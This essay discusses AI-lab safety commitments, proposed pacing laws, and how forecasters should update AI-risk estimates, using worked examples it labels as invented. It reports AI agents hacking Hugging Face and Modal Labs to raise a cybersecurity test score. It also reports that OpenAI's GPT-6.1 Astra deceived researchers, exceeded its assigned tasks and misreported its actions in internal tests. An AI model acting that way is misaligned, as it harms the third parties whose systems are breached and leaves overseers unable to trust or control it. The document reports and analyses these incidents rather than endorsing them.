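On November 9 President Macron hosted a meeting in Paris that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Canadian prime minister's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signers as six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral) and four civil-society groups.

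Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day after the Canadian text, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to the list of endorsers but omits Sakana AI, one of the original ten companies. The extra countries probably appear because the call was still open to new endorsements. The Dutch version also adds "verification" to the urgent priorities, which is a small improvement.

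The most significant non-signatories were the United States, China, Google and Meta. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did take part in the discussions, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Elon Musk had welcomed Amodei's September proposal, but none of his companies is on either list. It was apparently easier to endorse a slower pace in general than to sign specific promises.

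Some of those promises are weak. Developers promise to support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in line with existing practices, so a company that lets few outsiders evaluate its models could continue to do so. The signers also promise to follow strict safety standards, but only those that national authorities have set or recognized, so the promise requires little of them in a country without such standards.

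The promise about shutdowns is firmer. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use, even if the models have never been released. But the declaration doesn't specify when a company must use these mechanisms or set a common limit on risk. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacked effective enforcement.

### The laws that developers asked for

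On November 30, in his second essay on pacing, Amodei outlined a binding law that could supply the missing limits. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how quickly AI can be used to build better AI, and government power to block risky training. The limit on speed might mean waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

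This rule would slow development relatively little now and much more when AI is improving fastest, which is the situation that worries Amodei. To illustrate with invented building times, if a new generation took nine months to build, a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen the cycle by between a fifth and a third. If AI researchers cut the building time to one month, the same wait would reduce the number of generations from twelve a year to three or four.

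Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. Yet VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded on the same day for strict limits, which would restrict their own work.

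Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, was frustrated instead because he thought Amodei had asserted, without really arguing for it, that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs. If that assumption is wrong, a delay of a few months won't be enough.

What a company tells legislators in private is a better test than an essay. In October somebody leaked a draft federal safety bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft put the company's existing policy proposals into legal language and left out some measures the company wanted in law. He said the ideas about pacing were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to write them into policy.

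This explanation is plausible, since the September essay was only weeks old. But Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that in Washington a draft bill shows what its sponsor is asking for. He concluded that Anthropic would settle for a compromise he now found unacceptable. If legislators treat a company's draft as its opening demand, a weak draft can shape the law more than an essay calling for stronger rules.

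### Decisions that cost something

OpenAI revealed on July 21 that the agents that hacked Hugging Face had also hacked another company, Modal Labs, to try to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

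Rohin Shah had hoped for something like this in 2019, when he expected developers to learn from failures that weren't yet catastrophic. But OpenAI launched a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September, so the pause probably didn't delay the company much.

OpenAI's reported decision to cancel the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is stronger evidence. The company had planned to release it in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026). In internal tests, the model tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said it had done worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorized scope and at reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). The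 New York Times also reported that the model had failed to meet the company's safety standards (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*).

Microsoft and Google had released their chatbots in 2023 despite warnings, but in this case a developer found a fault before launch and cancelled the release. The fault was also relevant to catastrophic risk, because people who worry about loss of control fear a more powerful model that hides its actions and exceeds its permissions.

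Canceling the launch was a limited sacrifice, though. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and two other GPT-6 models the week before the news broke, so it still had new models to sell. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, about a month after the canceled launch was due. Customers also don't want an agent that ignores instructions and misreports its work, so a company that cared only about sales might have made the same choice. If OpenAI merely trained the successor to do better on the two tests, it may have hidden the fault instead of repairing it, which was Bergal's worry about developers before ChatGPT.

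Anthropic may turn out to have given up more. On the day it paused general releases, Amodei also disclosed that it had delayed training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Unlike the pause in releases, a delay in training slows the development of the models themselves. Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its lead at many points in its history, and that it would stop altogether if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders can't easily check how much it gave up, and no law requires it to keep its promise to stop.

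## Whether the conduct was surprising, and how far it should move an estimate

In 2023, while still at OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo explained in an online discussion why he had become less pessimistic. Another participant remembered his estimate of the chance of catastrophe as 85%, and Kokotajlo now put it at 70%. He said he was much less sure of this number than of his forecasts of when AGI would arrive.

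Kokotajlo mentioned a huge AGI project at Google DeepMind and the crowds of people starting companies based on language models. But he said these things were "already priced in", at least by him, because he had fully expected the big corporations to start racing hard at some point. The response to warnings was better than he expected. Hinton and Bengio had spoken out, the public and elites had been fairly receptive, and the big laboratories, especially OpenAI, kept repeating that superintelligent AI might kill everyone and that governments should regulate it. He also saw more attention to these issues inside OpenAI and some progress in alignment research.

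All this made one bad future less likely, in which the big companies unite in insisting that AGI is safe and keep the government convinced until it is too late. The bad future he considered most likely was still possible. In it, a government passes rules to fix the problem, but they fail and gain little time, perhaps because technology companies weaken them or because competition with China makes everyone reconsider when it is time to slow down.

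Someone who replied to Kokotajlo had become more pessimistic after watching the same events. This person also thought things were going better than their median prediction, but much of their hope had rested on two especially good futures that no longer seemed possible. In one, AI would stop improving before it reached human level. In the other, people would handle the risk unusually well, so that by this stage the leading companies would be making serious efforts to avoid a race and there would be fully worked-out proposals for regulation. Kokotajlo answered that he had decided by 2021 that both were very unlikely.

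### Losing the best futures and the worst ones

Both reactions can be reasonable. Suppose two people think that there are three possible futures and agree about how dangerous each one is, but disagree about how likely each one is. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Future | Risk of catastrophe | First person's probability | Second person's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers coordinate | 10% | 30% | 5% |
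| Ordinary racing | 50% | 40% | 55% |
| Reckless denial of any danger | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | | 47% | 60% |

The first person's estimate is 0.3 × 10% + 0.4 × 50% + 0.3 × 80% = 47%. Suppose events then rule out both coordination and reckless denial. Only ordinary racing remains, so both people move to 50%. The first has become more pessimistic and the second less so, even though they saw the same events.

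Real events rarely rule out a possible future completely. If what happened in 2023 was six times as likely under ordinary racing as under either of the other futures, the first person's estimate would rise from 47% to 49% and the second's would fall from 60% to 53%.

Events can turn out better than someone's median prediction and still leave them more worried, because a catastrophe estimate is an average over possible futures, and the median doesn't depend on how good the best ones are. If five equally likely futures carry risks of 5%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 70%, the median is 60% and the average is 51%. If the second-best future comes about, things have gone better than the median, but the estimate rises from 51% to 55%.

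It can also be good news when extreme outcomes become less likely. In his 2024 talk, Ord said climate scientists had narrowed their likely range for the warming caused by doubling carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. This made both very good and very bad outcomes less likely, but Ord counted it as a reduction in existential risk because much of that risk came from the worst cases. Moderate warming does a lot of harm but is very unlikely to end civilization, so the lower chance of mild warming added little existential risk. With AI, many people think the moderate outcomes are dangerous too.

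Not everyone agrees about that. In *Success without dignity*, Holden Karnofsky wrote that danger from AI was likely by default but not assured, partly because companies might invest heavily in rewarding their models for the right behavior even if they weren't thinking about extinction. If ordinary racing carried a risk of 15% instead of 50%, the first person in the example would start with an estimate of 33% and lower it to 15% after ruling out the other two futures. They would lose as much hope of coordination as before, but coordination would have reduced the risk by less.

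### From chatbots to dangerous systems

Companies that fight over chatbots may still become careful once their systems could kill people. This was the main reason for doubting that the events of 2023 refuted Rohin Shah, who had expected developers to hold back out of fear for their own lives. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, shows how much difference it makes:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

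The odds of a hypothesis are its probability of being true divided by its probability of being false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone gives a 20% chance that developers will coordinate once AI becomes dangerous. An early race has a probability of 0.95 if developers will never coordinate and 0.6 if they will coordinate later. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.95, or about 0.63. After seeing the race, the person should lower the odds of coordination from 0.25 to about 0.16, which is a probability of about 14%.

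Someone who thinks habits form early might use 0.2 instead of 0.6, because developers who were going to coordinate would probably have started already. Evidence of the same race then lowers the estimate from 20% to 5%.

The objection about chatbots justifies a smaller update, but not ignoring the race altogether. To stay at 20%, a person would have to believe that an early race is exactly as likely whether or not developers coordinate later, which is hard to believe when many of the same managers would be making both decisions.

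The race changes the estimated risk of catastrophe less than it changes the estimated chance of coordination. If the risk is 10% with coordination and 60% without it, this person's estimate starts at 50%. The race raises it to 53% in the first case and to about 57% in the second. Even proof that developers will never coordinate could raise it only to 60%.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate how strong the evidence must be to justify a reported change. Kokotajlo's estimate fell from 85% to 70%, which lowered his odds of catastrophe from about 5.7:1 to 2.3:1. To justify that change, the events he listed must have been about 2.4 times as likely in futures that end well as in futures that end badly. Doubling an estimate from 10% to 20% requires evidence nearly as strong in the other direction.

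Kokotajlo also said in the discussion that anyone below about 20% was being very unreasonable. Another participant objected that 70% and 20% are fairly close in odds. Moving from one to the other takes less evidence than moving from 90% to 99%. Two sensible people could therefore differ that much because one had seen a few things the other hadn't.

### Why an expected race can't raise the average

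In the first version of the coordination example, the person should have thought beforehand that an early race was 88% likely. An early race would lower their probability of later coordination from 20% to 14%, while no early race, which had a 12% chance, would raise it to 67%. Weighted by likelihood, the two results average exactly 20%.

LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that a high chance of weak evidence in one direction must always be balanced by a low chance of strong evidence in the other. If a person expected their estimate to be higher or lower on average after seeing the evidence, they could move to that average now.

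In a May 2023 essay, Carlsmith called it a mistake to conclude, as many people do, that you should never be able to predict which way your estimate will move. The person in the example could be 88% sure of becoming more pessimistic about coordination, but they couldn't expect to become much more pessimistic, because they already mostly expected the race.

Carlsmith illustrates this with a boat trip, an example he got from Katja Grace. You think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles downstream, and if there isn't one, a sign a mile ahead will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. You will probably pass the place where the sign would be and see nothing, and then your risk will be 10%. You can predict that increase now and still be right to put the risk at 8%. But if you reach that place and suddenly feel that the risk is 50%, the missing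 sign can't account for that increase.

A similar limit applies to any estimate. A person should never think there is more than a 50% chance that their estimate will double, or more than a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold. Someone who said 5% in 2021, but thought a commercial race was likely and would raise their estimate to 10%, should have said more than 5% already.

Carlsmith thought he had made this kind of mistake himself. His 2021 report gave a 5% risk of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the dangerous kind of AI would exist by then, which together imply a risk of only about 8% once such AI exists. When he imagined facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more scared than an 8% risk would warrant. He more than doubled his 5% estimate soon after publishing it.

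The events after ChatGPT had a similar effect on him. He wrote that people had long worried about race dynamics, and then Google declared a code red and Microsoft's chief executive announced that the race was starting. He had expected AI to improve quickly and already knew of these fears, but he still became more worried at a gut level. He suspected that he had believed these things only in the abstract.

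A person's estimate might have risen after ChatGPT because they had finally taken in something they already believed. The new estimate may well be better, and Carlsmith thinks it is best to say "oops" in such a case instead of defending the old one for the sake of consistency. But the race then isn't new evidence for the higher estimate. It only drew attention to a mistake in the lower one, and people who hadn't made that mistake have no reason to raise their estimates in response.

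### A race can raise the risk without raising the estimate

The climate example also shows two ways for a risk to change, which Ord calls causal and evidential. People cut their carbon emissions below what they would otherwise have been, a causal change that made the world safer. The change was evidential when scientists narrowed the estimated range for warming, because they learned more about the world without altering it.

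Developers' conduct can increase the danger from AI or provide evidence about it. A race that leaves less time for alignment research increases the danger. A company that ignores its own reviewers may do no harm on that occasion, but it gives outsiders a better idea of what it will do later. Bing's launch did both, since it drew more money into AI and showed what Microsoft was willing to release.

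People who say that the race made a catastrophe more likely and people who say that estimates already accounted for the race can both be right. One participant in an online discussion put the risk of catastrophe at about 60%, and at about 45% if there were no race. Suppose, for illustration, that this person was 90% sure there would be a race. The risk with a race must then be about 62%. Racing adds about 17 percentage points to the risk, but learning for certain that there is a race raises the estimate by less than two points, because the 60% already included most of the effect.

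Scott Alexander's complaint that OpenAI was using up the time left for research doesn't depend on anyone having been surprised, because people are no less responsible for a harm that others saw coming. Preventing the race would also have been worth a lot, even to someone whose estimate of the risk barely moved when it started.

### Counting the same race several times

After ChatGPT's release, the news reported many separate signs of haste, including Google's faster reviews, the Bing chatbot, Bard's botched advertisement and, later, OpenAI's short testing of GPT-4o. Readers may be tempted to raise their estimate of AI risk a little for each one.

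In the coordination example, the first sign of a race lowered the chance of later coordination from 20% to 14%. Further signs aren't independent of the first, because once companies are racing, hasty launches are likely whether or not those companies become careful later. If each of four further signs had a probability of 0.95 without later coordination and 0.9 with it, all five signs together would lower the chance from 20% to about 11%. Applying the first sign's likelihood ratio to all five, as if they were independent, would lower it to about 2.5%.

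A later event justifies a large update of its own if people wouldn't have expected it from an ordinary race. A company hiding a dangerous test result from the government would qualify, but another clumsy chatbot launch wouldn't.

People can also count the same thing more than once by treating a cause and its effects as separate evidence. Someone might raise their estimate because companies are racing, again because AGI will arrive sooner, and again because researchers will have less time. If racing makes AGI arrive sooner, which in turn leaves researchers less time, all three are the same piece of bad news.

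Optimists can double count evidence too. *My AI Vibes are Shifting*, a forum post from 2025, lists reasons for lowering an estimate from 5% to 1% and acknowledges in a footnote that one of them may be double counting. A reader replied that it wasn't clear why these reasons added up to such a large fall. The fall is only four percentage points, but it requires evidence about five times as likely in futures without a catastrophe as in futures with one.

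### Checking what people say they expected

People can easily say after the fact that they expected a race. Kokotajlo can point to a story he published in 2021, in which investors invest heavily in chatbots and no developer ever pauses, though he didn't call it a race at the time. The person who replied to him described hopes that had disappeared but didn't point to any record of how likely those hopes had once seemed, so nobody else can check whether they remembered accurately.

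Vague forecasts cause a similar problem, because almost any event seems to confirm them. Someone who warned in 2017 that people would respond badly to AI could cite a rushed launch, a weak law or a panicky law as proof. Carlsmith complains about pessimists who say their view makes no confident predictions before the final disaster, but then want credit for earlier bad news. He once overheard someone say they would accept evidence as a reason for concern, but only theoretical arguments as a reason for comfort.

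The race can be evidence for pessimism only if restraint would have been evidence against it. Suppose Google and Microsoft had responded to ChatGPT by agreeing to a year of joint safety testing. A pessimist who would have called that meaningless, because chatbots are harmless and restraint is easy, should give the race very little weight too. One who would have been greatly encouraged can be somewhat discouraged by the race. The more likely they had thought such an agreement was, the more the race should discourage them.

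Whether developers' conduct was surprising also depends on how intense a race someone expected. Grace suspects that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any nonzero pressure as unlimited. A forecaster who said "companies will race" may have imagined them spending slightly less on safety or almost nothing. Someone could therefore foresee the race correctly and still be surprised by how much or how little care companies took.

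The five kinds of events below differ a lot in how much they should have surprised people. None of the earlier forecasters gave a probability for any of them, so the sizes of the updates are rough judgments.

### The largest companies join the race

Hardly anyone who wrote about the subject before ChatGPT assumed big companies would stay out of the race. Google and Facebook already had giant models in Kokotajlo's story, and Paul Christiano expected the first developers of powerful AI to have rivals close behind them. Ord said people had long known that racing could lead developers to cut corners, but he called the entry of the largest companies in 2023 "something new".

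Developers' conduct was a bigger surprise to people who had expected a few laboratories full of worried researchers to set the pace. There may have been many such people. *AGI in sight*, an essay from early 2023, describes humanity as already losing the end-game for AGI, and notes that people who hear this are reliably surprised. Some of that surprise, though, was probably about how soon AGI might come rather than who was building it.

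The hope of avoiding a race may also have been less widely shared than its supporters remember. When Alexander wrote that everyone in the early 2010s had been trying to avoid one, a reader asked who "everyone" was, since it certainly hadn't included the big technology companies, the chipmaker Nvidia or academia. A plan that depends on rich companies staying out of a profitable business is unlikely to work if those companies don't know about it.

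Once ChatGPT had attracted millions of users, Google was likely to respond in almost any scenario, including one in which it later agreed to limits. Most of the new information was therefore about how popular and useful language models had become. Someone who has already updated on that should become only slightly more pessimistic because large companies wanted a share of the market. The exception is someone who had been counting on the smaller laboratories to be able to stop, since those laboratories now depended on the large companies, which made stopping harder.

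### Bing's release

The release of the Bing chatbot was a clearer surprise. It surprised even Zvi Mowshowitz, who was already very pessimistic, and it was less careful than the releases in Ajeya Cotra's scenario, in which companies at least deal with insults and other obvious faults before they sell a model. Kokotajlo had less reason to be surprised, because he had described companies retraining chatbots that had offended people.

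The release justifies a moderate update about how much testing a large company will do when it sees a competitive opportunity, and a much smaller update about the risk of catastrophe. The chatbot couldn't hurt anyone physically, and Microsoft restricted it within days, much as Shah would have predicted. Developers who would be careful with dangerous systems might easily have made the same mistake with a harmless one.

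Microsoft's test in India without the safety board's approval deserves more weight than the threats, though fewer people have heard of it. The public launch was still months away, so waiting for approval would probably have done Microsoft little harm. If a company skips an easy check, it is harder to believe that it will accept a burdensome one. None of the forecasts covered anything so specific, but people who had trusted internal safety boards should have become noticeably more pessimistic.

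Microsoft's timing is also a reason to doubt that a leader will use its lead to be careful. According to Ord, Microsoft went after search, the most valuable part of Google's business, at what may have been the moment of its largest lead in AI. In the 2013 race model, a comfortable lead allows a developer to take more precautions. Microsoft instead used its lead to challenge Google, because it expected the lead to shrink. But it had never promised to do otherwise, so its conduct is stronger evidence about commercial companies in general than about the safety-focused ones.

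### Safety-focused companies at the frontier

The companies had mostly announced their plans. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that it needed to be at the cutting edge, and Anthropic said when it was founded in 2021 that it would build large models. Anyone who had read these statements should hardly have changed their estimate of the risk when the companies were building some of the best models in 2023. People who thought founding DeepMind and OpenAI was a mistake were saying so before they could have seen much of the race that followed.

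Anthropic held back its first chatbot in 2022 and said in 2023 that it didn't want to speed up AI progress, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that it would stay a little behind the leaders. The release of Claude 3 in March 2024 would have moderately surprised that reader, and the company's later argument that it had to be at the front would have been a bigger surprise. Neither would have surprised someone who had always expected commercial pressure to outweigh the company's caution.

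The causal and evidential effects differ most for this observation. Safety-focused companies may have sped AI up considerably, and critics who blame them for it may be right. But the effect was already known by 2022, and a well-informed person's estimate already included most of it.

Events inside the companies were harder to foresee. In 2023 Kokotajlo listed OpenAI's growing attention to the biggest risks among his reasons for hope. By the summer of 2024 OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment team, and Kokotajlo had left and was complaining that the company discouraged publishing research on those risks. Anyone who had lowered their risk estimate because of OpenAI's growing attention should have raised it again after these developments.

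### Rewritten promises

OpenAI's promise to stop competing dates from 2018, but Anthropic made its promise to pause in September 2023. No forecast from before ChatGPT could have covered Anthropic's promise, so the fair way to judge whether its conduct was surprising is to compare it with what people believed about the promise while it was in force.

Many close observers had treated Anthropic's pledge as a firm commitment and were surprised when the company dropped it in February 2026. Yudkowsky said afterwards that he had never believed in it. Christiano had less reason to be surprised, because he had doubted years earlier that serious agreements could rest on trust alone. Attentive readers also had some warning from a footnote about less careful rivals that Anthropic added in October 2024.

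For people who had relied on the promise, Anthropic's decision to drop it is the most important of the five observations. The promise was specifically about how the company would treat a dangerous model, while chatbot launches are only indirect evidence of that. Anthropic also dropped it when its leaders expected to cross the next thresholds within about two years.

But a company that would never pause alone might still pause together with its rivals, and Anthropic has asked for laws that would make everyone slow down. Dropping the promise is strong evidence that Anthropic would not pause alone, but much weaker evidence that it would not pause if its rivals did too.

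Suppose someone thought there was a 30% chance that Anthropic would stop alone if its models became too dangerous. They might think that the company had a 20% chance of dropping the promise if that was true, and a 70% chance if it wasn't. Their 30% should then fall to about 11%. (All of these numbers are invented, as are the ones that follow.)

In November 2026 Anthropic paused its general releases and disclosed that it had delayed training. If a company that would stop alone was three times as likely to do this as one that wouldn't, the person's estimate should rise from 11% to about 27%, almost where it was before the two large updates. Someone who noticed only the broken promise, or only the pause, would have a very different view of the company.

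The factor of three may be too large. No leading rival had to stop when Anthropic did, but all the companies had been calling for a slower pace, and a pause in releases can be short. If Anthropic resumes as soon as a competitor releases something better, most of the second update should be undone.

### The public and governments respond

The response to ChatGPT surprised the pessimists more than the race did, but it was a reason for less pessimism. In *AI #14*, from the week in 2023 when the heads of the three leading laboratories signed the statement on extinction, Mowshowitz noted that nobody laughed this time when the question came up at the White House, and wrote that this "gives one hope". Bing had alarmed him less than four months earlier. Carlsmith also thought that the world's sympathy had surprised some pessimists, "however marginally".

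People like Kokotajlo had thought it quite possible that companies would deny the danger and governments would believe them, so this response was a good reason for them to lower their estimates of the risk. Shah and Christiano had expected people to become more concerned as the evidence improved, so they had less reason to change theirs. The person who replied to Kokotajlo had hoped for detailed proposals and serious efforts to prevent a race, and could reasonably be disappointed by the same response.

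Some of the good news didn't last. Someone who had lowered their estimate of the risk because of President Biden's executive order on AI should have raised it part of the way back when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The laws in Europe, California and New York are a reason not to raise it all the way.

Kokotajlo's 2023 comment suggests a limit to how reassuring those laws are. Both the bad future he thought most likely and the good one he hoped for begin with governments passing rules about AI, so passing them doesn't show which future is coming. A government holding back a dangerous model for years, against its developer's wishes, would be much better evidence of the good one.
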